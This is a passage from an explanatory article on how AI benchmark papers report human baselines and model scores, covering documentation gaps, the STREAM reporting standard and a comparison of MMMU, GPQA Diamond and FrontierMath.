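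More data would not fully solve the problem, because people and models find different things hard. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people did worst on the mathematical and rule-following prompts (76%) and best on the image prompts (84%). Models scored 98% on the mathematical ones and 83% on images. The percentages come from different sets of prompts, so only the order is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 means an exactly reversed order. A single scale can't represent both orders. Removing the eight benchmarks gives a sensible ranking of people, but the result then applies only to technical and scientific exam questions, as the lab acknowledges.

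### What papers report

Most benchmark papers include no human baseline. In their review of 445 papers, Bean and colleagues found one in 146 of the 451 entries they coded (32.4%). The entries may outnumber the papers because a few papers had more than one. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Model scores are often poorly documented too. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold 51.9% of the time.

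According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found that existing human baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support comparisons between people and AI.

STREAM is an attempt to fix the documentation. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but they expect much of it to apply elsewhere. Besides the details of who took part, a report must at least give the human score, how long people had and which tools they could use. For full marks, it must add a measure of uncertainty for the human score, any important differences between the human test and the model's, how the testers motivated people and how long a typical question actually took. Of the three benchmarks with a human test, FrontierMath comes closest:

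| Information | MMMU | GPQA Diamond (OpenAI's experts) | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Yes | No | Yes |
| Qualifications | Yes | Only that they had PhDs | Yes |
| How testers recruited them | No | No | Yes |
| Tools allowed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time allowed | No | No | Yes |
| Pay or prizes | No | No | Yes |
| Time actually spent | No | No | Partly, from a survey |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the standard with an invented study of 15 experts, who earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, can take breaks, and have a time limit based on a trial with three other people. The experts average 62%, with a 95% range of 51.7% to 72.3%. The uncertainty is about ten points either way, even with five times as many experts as MMMU had in each subject.

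The standard covers only what a report discloses, so a report on a badly designed human test could still meet it. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a test that doesn't bring out people's best performance sets the baseline too low and can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

Developers can also meet the standard without testing people if they explain why, for instance by giving the estimated cost, and offer another point of comparison. For a less advanced model, that could be a leading model's score. Otherwise, a panel of experts could agree in advance on which scores would be worrying. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each new model is compared only with the last, the absolute level of performance can rise a long way without anyone noticing.
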